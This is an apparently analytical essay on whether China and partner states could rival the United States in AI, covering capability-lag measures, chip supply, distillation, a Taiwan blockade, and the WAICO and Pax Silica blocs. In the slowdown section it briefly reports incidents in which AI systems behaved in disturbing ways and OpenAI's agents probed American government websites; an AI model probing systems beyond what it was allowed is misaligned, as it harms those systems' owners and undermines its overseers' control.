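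A bloc that was falling behind could also use chokepoints. Sytsma simulated a follower that restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and infrastructure once the leader's income is five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases where AI did not accelerate its own improvement, but in only 6 per cent of the cases where it did. Limiting the leader's sales in third countries achieved much less in both situations. The follower should therefore act early, but a government may find this hard to justify to its trading partners when the gap still looks small.

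Access to AI models could also become a chokepoint if foreign companies and ministries came to depend on systems that run in the leader's data centres. The provider could cut them off. It could also see what they asked, which is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Chinese companies have mostly released open-weight models instead, with published parameters that anyone can run on their own hardware. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 700 million downloads and 180,000 derivative models, according to the Cipher Brief article. Open-weight models spread Chinese technology and technical standards, but Beijing cannot switch off copies on servers abroad.

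### First movers and fast adopters

Much American policy rests on the belief that whoever reaches the most advanced AI first will gain a lasting advantage. This belief is also the economic core of the dominance doctrine. Anthropic hopes that democracies can "secure a commanding lead by 2028" through export controls and measures against distillation, and so avoid a close race with the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic would benefit commercially from some of these measures, though many people with no such interest share the belief.

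In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the idea that being first is what counts. On the usual account, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits while others catch up. Ding's account focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity only as they spread through many industries over decades. The country that spreads them most widely rises. To do so, it needs above all a large supply of people with ordinary engineering skills, and links between universities and industry that keep those skills current.

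Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. Historians often explain Britain's rise by its lead in cotton textiles, whereas Ding stresses the spread of iron machinery across British industry, which depended on a broad class of practical mechanics. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries, but the United States became the leading economy. American firms had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them, but the United States computerised its economy faster, helped by universities that trained far more computer scientists and software engineers.

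Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and other causes were at work in each. The United States had a vast home market and abundant resources, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s. The cases are stronger evidence against the first-mover account, because in two of them a country that led in the most advanced industry of the day did not become the leading power.

Some of Ding's readers conclude that China will win because it deploys technology so quickly, but Ding himself has described a Chinese "diffusion deficit". He judges that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and its businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, for example. As evidence of fast deployment, the Cipher Brief article cites ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, which has more than 100 million daily users, and China's 54 per cent share of the world's new industrial robots. Chinese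 policy also points towards diffusion. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027. Chan (2026), a China specialist, told a committee of the US Congress that Beijing's goal is to use AI as a general-purpose technology and not to reach AGI. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian newspaper's account of the CNAS report, gives Stokes's slightly different judgement that AGI is not a formal national goal but is gaining importance, and that the latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it.

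Data on AI use do not yet show which country is ahead. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States came 24th with 28 per cent, and China was well below that. But Microsoft's estimates start from data on its own products, which are a poor guide to use in China. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. The EU's statistical office found that 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The 2025 share ranged from about 5 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark.

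Adoption figures measure how many people or firms use AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a company that has rebuilt its accounting around AI agents. Adoption also needs scale before it becomes power. The Emirates will not become a great power by leading Microsoft's ranking, although Segal notes that middle powers hope wide use will matter as much as invention. For the United States and China, productivity by industry would be more informative, but neither country's statistics can yet separate the effect of AI from everything else. Investment is a poor substitute because it mostly shows who is trying to be first. American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's $9.3 billion, according to CFR, but that comparison leaves out the estimated $900 billion that the Chinese government has spent over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

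Ding and the first-mover school disagree less about history than about whether AI resembles past technologies. Steam engines did not design better steam engines, but if AI systems take over AI research, the leader's technology could improve faster than followers could learn to copy it, and Ding's precedents would no longer apply. The results of Sytsma's simulations depend on the same question. If people and machines keep improving AI together at a pace others can follow, Moll and Imas's figure of 4 to 5 per cent is a sensible guide to the next 15 years, and a country with more engineers, cheaper electricity and more businesses willing to adopt AI would start to catch up with the country that has the best model. In that case, a rival bloc could increase its power considerably without ever taking the lead.

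## Could China and its partners take the lead from the United States?

Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones range from under two months to about nine, and much of that spread comes from analysts comparing different things.

### The measured gap

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Developers of closed models don't release the parameters. The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The British government's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber skills. It judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models that came out four to seven months earlier. Through most of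 2025 that gap was six to ten months. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, adds in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on short tasks.

Both numbers are imperfect measures of how far China is behind. Edwards and Emberson's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google also publish some, and Alibaba keeps several of its best models closed. AISI's result covers only hacking, and a model that is weak at hacking can still be strong at ordinary programming.

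Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. Every model at the frontier was American. That comparison ends around the start of 2026. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI later made a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July. That estimate is much less certain than the others because it relies on a single cyber benchmark of 41 tasks.

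Percentages make the gap between the best American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Chinese models trailed by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap "has closed almost completely". The 2.7 per cent comes from a website where people vote between two models' answers. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the ratings as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. On the usual formula for such ratings, a difference of 39 points means that voters prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so dividing one rating by the other is meaningless. Bloomberg Intelligence, which uses a different ranking, found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May (*China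 narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent.

The choice of index matters as much as the choice of unit. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a study by a pseudonymous analyst, measured Kimi K3 on two indices in the same week. The model was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, where programming and agent tasks make up 58 per cent of the weighting, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

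Both of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, can be much longer. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the ECI, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 expects Chinese models to match it in about March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of eleven months, with a plausible range of roughly nine to fourteen.

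Comparisons of released models also understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and American laboratories may test their models for longer than Chinese laboratories do before selling them.

The gap has widened again in the most recent readings. In late November 2026 the leading American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could reach nine months, up from an estimate of three to six months in September. The widening is partly due to a change in the index's methods a few weeks earlier, which hurt Chinese models slightly.

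### What a lag in months means

One common measure of AI ability is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In software engineering, this length has been doubling about every four months. If China repeats American progress L months later, American models can do tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as Chinese models can. With a seven-month lag, the tasks are about 3.4 times as long (2^1.75).

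| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 13 months | 9.5 | 3.6 |

So when the follower's models can do ten-hour tasks, a leader seven months ahead can do tasks of about 34 hours. This estimate assumes that a lag on a general index also applies to task length, which researchers measure mostly on programming. It also shows why people interpret the same lag so differently. A country that is always seven months behind eventually gets every capability, but while progress stays this fast, its best models can only do tasks at most a third as long as the leader's can.

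### Chinese chips and Chinese power

To take the lead with its own resources, China would need far more computing power than its factories supply. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs, and experts think a leading model could need millions of chips by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

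Huawei's immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. South Korean firms make most of it, and American rules bar its sale to China. Huawei has used up much of its foreign stock and has put a slower kind of memory into half of this year's chips. Chinese memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's total advantage in computing power would therefore fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

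The other obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least then.

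CFR claims that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, under which the claim would be true only if Nvidia's own output rose more than sevenfold. Epoch AI's estimates are still discouraging for Beijing.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on some measures that matter for running models. Its newest chip may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's, assuming a guessed price of $20,000, and Huawei links more chips into one system. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that it intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. One likely reason is that the programming tools for Chinese chips are, according to Epoch AI, buggy,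 badly documented and unstable. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips wherever they can get them.

China's total computing power is less clear. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a five-to-one American advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about sixteen to one, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, at nearly forty to one for AI data centres, according to Exame (2026). The estimates probably differ partly because some analysts count the chips in China and others count the chips that Chinese companies use. Chinese companies rent a great deal of capacity abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, but cloud providers do not publish how much, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot find out either unless it makes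 providers identify their customers.

China relies so heavily on rented and imported hardware that 80,000 Hours expected American chips to supply about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the American rule of November 2026 against remote access. Before the rule, Oracle had already cancelled a deal worth about $7 billion under pressure from the Trump administration. The deal would have given Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacked hardware.

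Beijing restricts the supply too. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Chinese regulators had not let them in, according to The Indian Express. The H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. The Chinese government appears willing to be short of chips now to build an industry that Washington cannot cut off.

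Electricity is China's clearest advantage, but it does little to relieve the country's shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its capacity at 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. DeepSeek's site is to have about one gigawatt, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's power use per H100 equivalent, the site would need about 480,000 of them to use that much electricity, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026. American companies are short of electricity rather than chips, and local opposition to data centres could worsen that shortage, but they would have to stop building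 for years before China's surplus power gave it the lead.

### Copying

Chinese models are better than China's supply of chips would predict. Researchers estimate that a sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power should put Chinese laboratories about 13 months behind, twice the lag of six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes the difference to distillation and compares its effect to having four times as many chips. This is consistent with the researchers' estimate, which implies that each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months and a fourfold increase about six and a half.

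This probably gives distillation too much credit. Followers have other, lawful ways to catch up, and comparing the predicted lag with the actual one cannot easily separate their effects from those of distillation. Epoch AI's list of these ways includes researchers changing jobs, published papers, and the encouragement of knowing that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

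American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of copying on a huge scale. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. US officials have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from export to China, and a recent study presents numerical patterns in published Chinese models as evidence of such training. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic has the best view of traffic on its own servers, but it competes with Alibaba and wants tighter controls on Chinese access.

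Even if all the accusations are true, distillation is a poor way to take the lead. The copier needs a better model to copy, so its gains run out as it catches up. It also needs the leader to keep selling access. Western laboratories now hide more of their models' reasoning, Anthropic announced stronger defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that this is already causing trouble for DeepSeek. If distillation stopped working, the estimate above implies that China's lag would gradually approach 13 months.

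Stealing a model's parameters would help a rival more than imitating the model, because the rival would have the original at once, without months of work. It would still need chips to run the model, and with a sixteenth of the computing power it could run far fewer copies. Its advantage would also fade within months as the victim released something better, unless the stolen model was good enough at AI research to help build the next one. CNAS treats theft by either side as a serious possibility, and recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

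Smuggled chips matter less than either. One network that American authorities uncovered moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, enough for about 4,000 chips at $40,000 each. There are surely other networks, but governments can hinder them. After Malaysia began requiring permits for chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Smuggled memory would help Huawei more, but Epoch AI calculates that even with ten times China's entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

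### A blockade or seizure of Taiwan

China could also try to take the lead by cutting off its opponents' supply of advanced chips. TSMC has a plant in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies near its level, and neither could replace it quickly. A blockade that halted exports, or a war that damaged the plants in Taiwan, would remove most of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia alone produces in a year.

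Huawei would keep most of its production, because SMIC makes its current processors on the mainland. China would then be the largest maker of new AI chips. It would also lose a great deal, because TSMC also makes the American chips that Chinese companies buy and rent. Without foreign memory and old stock, Huawei could make the equivalent of about half a million H100s at this year's rate. Chinese chip plants also need parts and servicing from Dutch, Japanese and American firms, whose governments would very probably forbid both.

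The chips already in American data centres would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies owned about 14 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei would need sixteen years to match that at its 2026 rate of production, or a year and a half if it somehow raised its output tenfold. A blockade of a few months would slow the growth of American computing capacity but not end the American lead. China would take the lead only if the stoppage lasted several years and Chinese chip production expanded rapidly in the meantime.

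Seizing the plants would probably not give China their output. They depend on foreign machines, materials and software, and on thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. An invasion would also bring enormous military and economic losses. If China acted out of fear of falling behind, as in RAND's *Mushroom Cloud Computing* scenario, it would aim to hold everyone back. A Chinese government that was gaining on the United States would have less reason to do that.

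### A slowdown that China does not match

*La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supported some form of slowdown in AI development after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unexpected and disturbing ways. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to go along. Dario Amodei accepts that China's progress limits what the companies can do. He argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

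The forward-looking lag is the better measure of that lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on the ECI in July 2026, by scaling01's calculation, and Mythos Preview about 161. Moonshot has been improving by 13.8 points a year. If all American progress had stopped in July, Moonshot would have caught up in about five months. If American progress had continued at half of OpenAI's usual rate of 14.3 points a year, Moonshot would have needed about ten months.

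These calculations assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which is doubtful. If distillation and imitation account for half of China's catching up, a slowdown at the frontier would leave Chinese laboratories less to copy and slow them too. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks the usual argument against slowing down is weaker than it looks. The United States could also tighten its chip controls while slowing down. The risk of losing the lead is greatest if Chinese laboratories have their own ideas but lack the computing power to pursue them, because a long enough pause would give them time to acquire the chips.

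The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the Associated Press reported a wider pause, after OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The measured gap with China grew over those months, though new limits on Chinese access to chips may explain some of the increase.

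In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with a slowdown and getting no clear answer. She thinks Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, and that most of these would not change who leads during a pause. China has surplus electricity but lacks the chips to use it. Its government collects vast amounts of data, but laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and the specialised data that now drives much of the improvement is scarcer in China. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries.

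Her argument is strongest for a pause of months. Over several years China could train more researchers, build more chip plants and develop its own market for training data, so the same advantages would matter more.

### What partners could add

China most lacks advanced chips, and its partners have few to offer. Russia has strong mathematicians and programmers and plenty of energy, but it has no advanced chip industry, and sanctions limit how many chips it can buy abroad. Many of its technical workers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Iran has gas and well-trained engineers, but it has regular power cuts and is also under sanctions. Both countries could supply cyber expertise and battlefield data, which would help more with military uses of AI than with training a leading general model.

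The Gulf states could contribute the most. They have cheap energy, land and money, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres. But these run mostly on American chips, whose export the US government can block by withholding licences. A Gulf government would need another supplier to change sides, and Huawei can't yet be one. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September 2026 that the company could not make enough AI equipment for the Chinese market and was therefore limiting its expansion abroad, according to Exame.

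The countries that have done most for China's AI host American hardware. Malaysia and Singapore provide most of the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and ByteDance has used a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. These governments have allowed the trade without joining a Chinese bloc. If they enforce the new American rule, China will lose more computing power than Russia, Iran and its other close partners could replace.

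Extra data from partner countries would help China least at the frontier of AI. Their language, medical and industrial data could make Chinese systems more useful in those countries. If Chinese chip production recovers in the 2030s, Gulf energy and capital would be much more valuable to Beijing than they are now.

### What forecasters expect

Some forecasts of Chinese parity have been premature. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a RAND researcher's commentary from May 2025, predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in computing power. It was right about computing power. Chinese models stayed at least four months behind on Epoch AI's index throughout 2025, though they came close on Stanford's measure, which is based on people's votes.

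In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trends on both indexes. On the Artificial Analysis trend, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February 2027. On the ECI trend, Chinese models would not overtake American ones. The November scores of 65 and 47 make the first forecast look unlikely, although they cannot be compared directly with July's because the index changed its methods. A trend based on a few months of releases is weak evidence in any case, because one very good or very bad model can reverse it.

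Chinese industry leaders have been more cautious than many Americans about China's prospects. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that they were playing down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States. That month, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Lin had a reason to sound modest, since Alibaba wanted more chips, but he also knew better than most outsiders how much the shortage was holding back Chinese AI.

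*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) is more optimistic about China's prospects. Gul writes that the United States has three leading laboratories, whereas China has dozens of strong developers that take turns in the lead. Having so many developers makes a Chinese breakthrough more likely to come from somewhere unexpected, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025. It also divides a small supply of chips among many companies, which is a disadvantage if the next advance needs one very large training run.

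China and its partners may be able to take the lead soonest on price. In a test for Bloomberg Businessweek, seven models built the same shopping website, and most of the sites worked fully. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. But OpenAI's budget model did the job for $4.35, according to El Financiero, so the Chinese models have a price advantage over the most expensive American models but not over all of them.

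## Would the states of a rival AI bloc hold together?

China's likely partners have few advanced chips to give it. They do have minerals, energy, markets and votes in international bodies. These would be worth more to Beijing if those countries stopped working with Washington, but hardly any have agreed to do that. The closest thing to a Chinese-led AI bloc is WAICO, and its members have promised each other less than allies usually do.

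### What WAICO's members have agreed to

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, as CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported. By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was citing 38 founding states. No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed.

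The best public account of the terms is *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority") by Anna Sytnik, a Russian member of an expert council on the BRICS group. Each member has one vote in WAICO's council, which is to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 states vote, 26 can pass a decision and 13 can block one, so China has no veto of its own. The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

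China has more influence over the organisation than its single vote gives it. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and receives notices from states that join. Members must consider regional balance when choosing a chair and secretariat staff, but no rule requires the posts to rotate. WAICO has no permanent independent body of scientific advisers, although it intends to help align technical standards. It can accept voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of contributions.

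The members do not pool chips, computing capacity or model parameters. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. China has separately promised AI application centres run with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. Xi Jinping also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 27 places a year for each of China's 37 partners, if no other country receives any.

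Even this modest organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and three days later the Foreign Ministry described China as the first state to ratify it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reports that Russia's government accepted it later that month. Many of the other founders had not finished ratifying when Sytnik wrote.

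WAICO is open to all states, and Beijing has used this to court its opponents and their allies. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az, which cited a Brussels news site. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The American invitation was probably a gesture, but it still fits badly with the idea of WAICO as an alliance against the United States.

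### Pax Silica and the American letter

Pax Silica is also loose, but its purpose is narrower and its members have more of what AI needs. It aims to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals, and to reduce dependence on adversaries for all three. It had 24 members in June 2026, including Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A further statement on AI had 35 signatories but asks for little more than a shared vision. The European Commission regards the Pax Silica declaration as a political statement with no legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper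 Global Times.

The Trump administration has tried to turn this into something firmer. On 15 November the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and proposed five working groups on topics such as supply chains and security. The ten signatories are fewer than half the June membership. No EU state signed, including the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

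On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement that they could not belong to both camps. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to make this clear. One line of the draft, quoted in the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not name China but refers to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with the department's own.

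It is not publicly known whether Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the State Department refused to discuss it. By October, however, the department was openly taking the same position. It told reporters that countries can't be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while they take a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*. No rule for expelling members has followed. Because Pax Silica is non-binding, The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* interprets the letter as an attempt to pressure countries into doing what the declaration does not require.

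Kazakhstan prompted the draft. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and the Americans celebrated the first Central Asian member and its large mineral reserves. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. It had economic reasons to do so. The government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley", and Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The Korea Times still described it as a member of both in October. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did more than a dozen other members, so its absence doesn't prove that Washington has punished it.

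### The hedging states

A government can hedge, keeping ties with both blocs so as not to depend on either, without joining both organisations. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration and hosts a new Anthropic office, yet says it is considering WAICO. Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and has the nickel and copper that chip and battery makers want. Mari Pangestu, the vice-chair of its National Economic Council, has said that it should be able to be part of both and "choose the best system". Bangladesh took observer status in WAICO.

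The Gulf states lean towards the United States, whose chips they need. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar belong to Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia has relied on direct deals with American companies, including one with Nvidia for advanced chips, but in September its AI company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model. A single Saudi company can therefore run Chinese software on American hardware. Membership lists don't show this kind of hedging, and American export licences would not easily prevent it.

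The EU has joined the American group while trying to depend on it less. On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a package of measures for technological sovereignty, including a second Chips Act and a law on cloud computing and AI, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip*. It signed the Pax Silica declaration later that month. French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, instead criticized digital sovereignty, telling the Financial Times that it can push states into duplicated and inefficient investment, according to XYZ's Polish report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

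Beijing endorses digital sovereignty by name. In a position paper it took to a UN meeting in July, China declared that all countries may choose their own path in digital technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). The principle appeals to governments that resent the American letter, but it also makes it awkward for Beijing to demand loyalty later, because it allows them to choose an American path.

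### When joining both pays

In a simple model, a threat like the American one should work when the expected penalty for joining both blocs exceeds the gain from adding the second. Suppose a government would gain 10 from one bloc and 4 from the other, in whatever units it values, and that the two gains add up. It gets 10 if it joins only the better bloc, and 14 minus the expected penalty if it joins both. It therefore does better by joining both as long as the expected penalty is below 4.

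If the penalty is now expulsion from the better bloc, with probability p, the expected penalty is 10p, so joining both is worthwhile while p is below 40 per cent. A government that saw a one-in-four chance of expulsion would expect 11.5 from joining both and would take the risk.

Only the bloc with the better offer can make an effective threat of expulsion. If the weaker bloc threatens it, a government that joins both still has its 10 and risks only the extra 4. This may partly explain why Washington is asking countries to choose while Beijing says that everyone is welcome. In general, a government does better by joining both when the risk of expulsion, p, is less than B/A, where A is the larger gain and B the smaller. If China's offer improved from 4 to 8, joining both would be the better choice at any risk below 80 per cent, so American threats would lose much of their force well before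 China had the better technology.

The assumption that the gains add up is doubtful. If Chinese models mostly do the same work as American ones, the second membership may be worth 1 instead of 4, and a risk of just over 10 per cent is enough to deter a state from joining both blocs. The penalty may also extend beyond AI, to tariffs or military protection. Japan could lose much more from a dispute with the United States than its place in Pax Silica, which helps to explain why it stays out of WAICO. Even so, a Japanese professor told The Korea Times that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

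The probability of expulsion also depends on what Washington would lose. Kazakhstan's minerals are a main reason for having it in Pax Silica, so its government can reasonably doubt that Washington would expel it. A small state with nothing scarce to sell has less protection. For a country under full American sanctions, A is close to zero on the American side, so Washington has no membership to take away. States with no other offer would therefore tend to be the most firmly attached to China, while those with the most to contribute could keep bargaining with both sides.

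### Why allies find advanced AI hard to share

If China had the best AI and wanted to reward its partners with access to it, it could give them the model's parameters or let them use the model on Chinese servers, but each method has a serious drawback.

If China gave its partners a model's parameters, it could never take them back. Unlike missiles, the model could be copied. Each partner could run as many copies as its hardware allowed, adapt them and pass them on. A thief would need to break into only the worst-guarded copy, so China would have to trust every partner's computer security for as long as the model was worth stealing.

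Remote access would protect China's model, but it would also let China watch its partners and shut them out, the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Beijing is already weighing limits on overseas access to some of its leading models for national security reasons. America's allies also worry about losing access. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Korea Times that access to advanced AI in countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

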